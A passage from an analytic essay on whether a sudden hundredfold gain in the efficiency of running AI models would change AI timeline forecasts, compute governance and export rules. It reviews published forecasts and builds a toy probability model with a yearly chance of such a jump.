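Better code for an unchanged model spreads fastest, but it can bring only a few-fold gain. A hundredfold gain would probably need a new algorithm or chip and take longer to spread.

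A new family of learning algorithms would be an even larger change. Steven Byrnes argues that such algorithms would take less than seven years to reach industrial scale. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet to billion-parameter models, specialized chips and a large trained workforce, and a successor could reuse much of this. His *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* gives a looser estimate of under ten years from the missing insight to widely used systems.

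One objection is that counting from AlexNet starts too late, because researchers had been running networks on graphics cards since 2004. Byrnes himself asked whether the field had been more active before AlexNet than he realized. The person he was debating accepted his reasoning, but still thought it much less likely than the alternatives that a new approach would both arrive and mature soon. Seven years is probably too long for a method that only makes existing networks cheaper to run, since developers would not have to learn a new way of training.

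### What can people do with cheaper answers?

The simplest use is to run more copies. Hardware that now supports one copy of a model could support 100, each working on a different job. This could greatly increase the amount of work AI does, but AI Impacts warns against treating easy copying as a jump in itself. Copying multiplies whatever advantage the new system has over the old one. A better audio player, for example, can spread to millions of computers quickly, but each copy replaces one that was only slightly worse.

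Another use is to make more attempts at the same problem. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} = 87\%$$

Making 100 attempts at a problem helps only if something can pick out the right answer, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. It also does little for problems the model almost never solves. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, 100 attempts raise the chance of success to only 0.01%.

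Operators could also let the model reason for longer before it answers. A hundredfold gain would not allow reasoning 100 times as long, though, because the KV cache grows with the text, so each new token requires reading more data. Suppose Llama 3 8B writes 4,000 tokens for one user, and cost is proportional to the amount of data the chip reads. If every byte became 100 times cheaper to read, the same money would buy about 54 times as many tokens. On a server that shares the weights among 128 users, it would buy only about 12 times as many, even if the larger caches fitted in memory. The increase would be larger for models with compressed caches.

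Some evidence suggests that longer reasoning helps, but its effect is hard to separate from other changes. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when developers began to use extra computation at the time of answering. It considers this change relevant but well short of a new paradigm. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo suggests another cause. Companies began to spend much more on reinforcement learning in 2024, so the better scores may come from better training as well as longer reasoning. A forecaster therefore cannot use the trend to work out how much a fixed model would gain from a hundred times as many reasoning tokens.

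Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. Kokotajlo expects growth in this spending to slow as reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, and cheaper attempts could postpone that slowdown. By Amdahl's law, though, if generating attempts takes 80% of the computation, a hundredfold reduction in that part would reduce the total by a factor of only 4.8.

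This is the main way a gain in running models could produce a better model. The gain alone doesn't change the existing weights, so on a single pass the model has the same knowledge, makes the same mistakes and gives each next token the same probability. Ordinary training on text would cost as much as before, unless the new method also sped up training.

### Who would benefit most?

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of cheaper computation. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets everyone, including those who already lead, get more from the same budget. For instance, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. Almost anyone could then afford to train one, but a company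 still willing to spend $1,000 could train a much better one.

That analysis concerns training, but the same argument applies to running a model. Suppose the reasoning needed to answer a hard question costs $1,000, and a hundredfold gain cuts this to $10. A university group can now afford it, while a laboratory that still spends $1,000 gets reasoning that would have cost $100,000 before. The laboratory keeps its lead as long as more reasoning still helps.

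The lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognizing handwritten digits, where classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Further gains in efficiency helped latecomers catch up, since the leaders had almost nothing left to improve. But in direct contests such as trading, even a slight lead can be worth a great deal.

Access may also be unequal from the start. Large developers increasingly keep their algorithms private and design their own chips. A published software method would spread evenly among people who have a model's weights, but if a chipmaker sold its first year's output to one company, that company's lead would widen.

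Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to encounter dangerous abilities first and others to reproduce them later. They want governments and companies to use the time in between to prepare defenses. If prices fall fivefold a year, an ability that costs 100 times more than most people can afford takes almost three years to become affordable. A sudden hundredfold gain from software could cut that to weeks if the model's weights were public. The largest developers could still run more copies of the model for defense, but that helps less in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be easier than defense.

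A hundredfold gain in the efficiency of running models would not change which models are covered by rules based on training computation. Suppose a rule applies to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a level that GPT-4 was the first to pass. A model below that limit would stay below it, even if users could make 100 attempts per question with the computation that one attempt used to take. The rule would be even less effective if the method also cut training computation a hundredfold, because developers could then train a model equal to GPT-4 with about $10^{23}$ operations.

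Pilz and colleagues favor oversight of large computing clusters partly because a cluster's size limits how many copies of a model its owner can run. After a hundredfold gain, a cluster 1% as large could run just as many copies. Developers would still train the most capable new models on large clusters, so overseeing those clusters would still help find new dangers, but it would do less to limit how widely people use existing models.

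Export rules have a similar weakness. According to Shafiq and Biewer, the United States rates chips partly by total processing performance, which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. They give the limits as 21,000 on this measure and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. An H200 scores about 15,800. Taalas's HC1 needs about 272 trillion operations a second to write 17,000 tokens a second. If these are counted as 8-bit operations, it scores about 2,200, although its unpublished peak may be higher. The HC1 also has no separate memory whose bandwidth a regulator could measure.

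The HC1 runs only one small model, so it would be a poor way around the rules. Groq's chip is a more serious case because its owner can change the weights. Like the HC1, Groq's chip has no external high-bandwidth memory, but it moves data on the processor at 150 terabytes a second, 31 times the H200's memory bandwidth.

### Do published forecasts allow for a jump?

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), extended smooth trends to estimate when developers could afford to train transformative AI. Transformative AI means AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take, using several comparisons with biology, such as the computation in a human brain. She then projected spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress until the available computation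 reached that amount. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra distinguished steady improvement from "breakthrough" progress that turns an impossible training task into a feasible one. But her yearly projection used smooth rates and didn't include a sudden gain that might arrive in a random year. She also assigned a 10% probability to all her anchors being far too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. That allowance makes late dates more likely, which is the opposite of what a sudden gain would do.

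Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticized the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay opens with an earlier estimate that compared computers with brains, Hans Moravec's 1988 projection of human-level AI for 2010. Yudkowsky did not trust the anchors, and he expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. He compared it to calculating in 1900 how much more effort an airplane needed, when the builders of 1920 would know things that nobody knew in 1900. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, he argued, people would probably find a better one first.

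Astral Codex Ten judges that no such shift had happened by 2026, but that he was right to expect earlier dates. Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly because she underestimated ordinary progress. She and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, expected effective computation (the amount of computation, adjusted for better algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. That gap compounds to a factor of 100 in just over four years, so underestimating steady growth threw the forecast off as much as missing a hundredfold breakthrough would have.

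Davidson's 2023 model includes a jump in spending, while techniques improve smoothly. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes the model's "wakeup time", when impressive demonstrations persuade investors to spend much more.

The AI Futures Project's current model is also smooth. It forecasts when an automated coder, meaning an AI that could replace a company's entire programming staff, will arrive, and when more capable systems will follow. It projects computation, human research and help from AI, and simulates many combinations of assumptions. Progress can accelerate because AI speeds up research, but no new method arrives at random, though Kokotajlo asks whether the model should give new paradigms "a % chance per year of changing the slope". The August 2026 version makes three estimates of the required ability by extending trends in METR's time horizons, in how much AI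 speeds up programmers and in company revenue.

The equation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) shows how a cheaper way to run models might enter such a forecast:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the level of algorithms, $E$ is the computation available for experiments, $\beta$ reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and $\lambda$ reflects how much experiments matter. Suppose a laboratory divides its chips equally between serving customers and experiments. If serving needed only a hundredth of the computation and demand stayed the same, the laboratory could almost double $E$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast. The equation has no term for a sudden rise in $A$.

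Forecasters adjust their results for things their models leave out, but usually toward later dates. Eli Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown errors and possible data shortages. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance by January 2030 to 60%. These adjustments may well be right, since plans often meet unexpected obstacles, but an outside advance is an unknown that would make the date earlier.

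Shafiq and Biewer prefer tracking each type of chip separately, along with whatever currently limits it, to fitting one trend line to GPUs. A forecaster could then raise the chance of a jump when, for example, a manufacturer solves a packaging problem. Shafiq and Biewer accept that extending the GPU trend probably causes no large errors until 2028. Their approach could give better warning than assuming a fixed yearly chance of a jump, but it needs much more information and covers only hardware.

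### A small forecast with a jump in it

A yearly chance is easy to add to an existing forecast. The 2% used here borrows Sempere's guess for AI on the assumption that a jump comes at some point, so it is a round number for illustration and not a measured rate. At 2% a year, the chance of a hundredfold gain within five years is

$$1 - 0.98^5 = 9.6\%$$

Take a milestone that depends on the price of running AI. A forecaster extends the trend and expects to reach it in 10 years, with a standard deviation of two years, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that it falls outside years 8 to 12. At a price fall of fivefold a year, a hundredfold gain is worth 2.9 years. Let $F(t)$ be the original chance of reaching the milestone within $t$ years, $p$ the yearly chance of the gain, and $S$ the years it saves. The new chance is

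$$F(t) + \left[1-(1-p)^t\right]\left[F(t+S)-F(t)\right]$$

The second term covers cases in which the milestone would have come up to $S$ years too late, but the gain has already happened. For a five-year forecast, $F(5)$ is 0.6% and $F(7.9)$ is 14.2%, so 13.6% of cases are close enough to benefit. Multiplying this by the 9.6% chance of a gain adds 1.3 percentage points, for a total of 1.9%.

| Yearly chance | Size of gain | Milestone within 5 years | Milestone within 7 years | Median wait |
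|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.6% | 6.7% | 10.0 years |
| 0.5% | 100 times | 1.0% | 8.1% | 9.9 years |
| 2% | 10 times | 0.9% | 8.7% | 9.8 years |
| 2% | 100 times | 1.9% | 12.0% | 9.6 years |
| 2% | 100 times, after three years to spread | 1.2% | 9.8% | 9.7 years |
| 2% | 1,000 times | 4.0% | 15.6% | 9.5 years |
| 10% | 100 times | 6.2% | 27.8% | 8.3 years |

In the central case, the chance of reaching the milestone within five years triples, but the median moves by only five months because the gain has probably not happened by then. Making the gain ten times larger hardly moves the median further, since a larger gain is no more likely to happen. Raising the yearly chance of the gain to 10% moves the median by more than a year and a half. The three-year delay for a chip removes about half of the added chance of reaching the milestone within five years.

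The probability of an early date grows this much only because the original forecast was so confident. Lifland's December 2025 forecast was much less confident, with a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. On a smooth curve through those dates, the same 2% chance of a hundredfold gain raises the probability by the start of 2028 from about 15% to 16% and brings the median forward by two or three months. Even that is generous, because it assumes that making networks cheaper to run by several years' worth of progress helps as much as the same number of years of general progress.

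Ordinary revisions shift a forecast's median more than allowing for an outside breakthrough does. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. It deserves more work than the chance of an outside breakthrough if the goal is a better median, but someone preparing for the worst case has more reason to add the jump to the forecast.

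### Counting past surprises twice

Adding a jump to a trend may count some progress twice if the trend already includes past surprises. If hundredfold gains arrive in 2% of years, they add an average of $0.02 \times \ln 100 = 0.092$ a year to the natural logarithm of efficiency. A fivefold yearly improvement adds 1.609, so the jumps would account for about 6% of that increase.

Removing that share from the trend would lower the smooth rate from 5-fold to about 4.6-fold a year. A milestone 10 years away would then be 10.6 years away, a delay of about seven months. This would more than cancel the five months by which the jump brings the median forward, but arrival well before the median would still be more likely than in a forecast with no jump.

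The full correction is right only if the measured period contained its share of jumps. The fivefold price trend comes from models released over about 19 months. If a hundredfold gain has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is a 97% chance that none happened in that time, and none is on record. The forecaster should therefore leave the trend as it is and add the jump separately.

A forecast needs no extra term for smaller outside advances, since the price trend already reflects many of them. The reason to add one is to allow for gains so large and rare that the measured trend is unlikely to include any.
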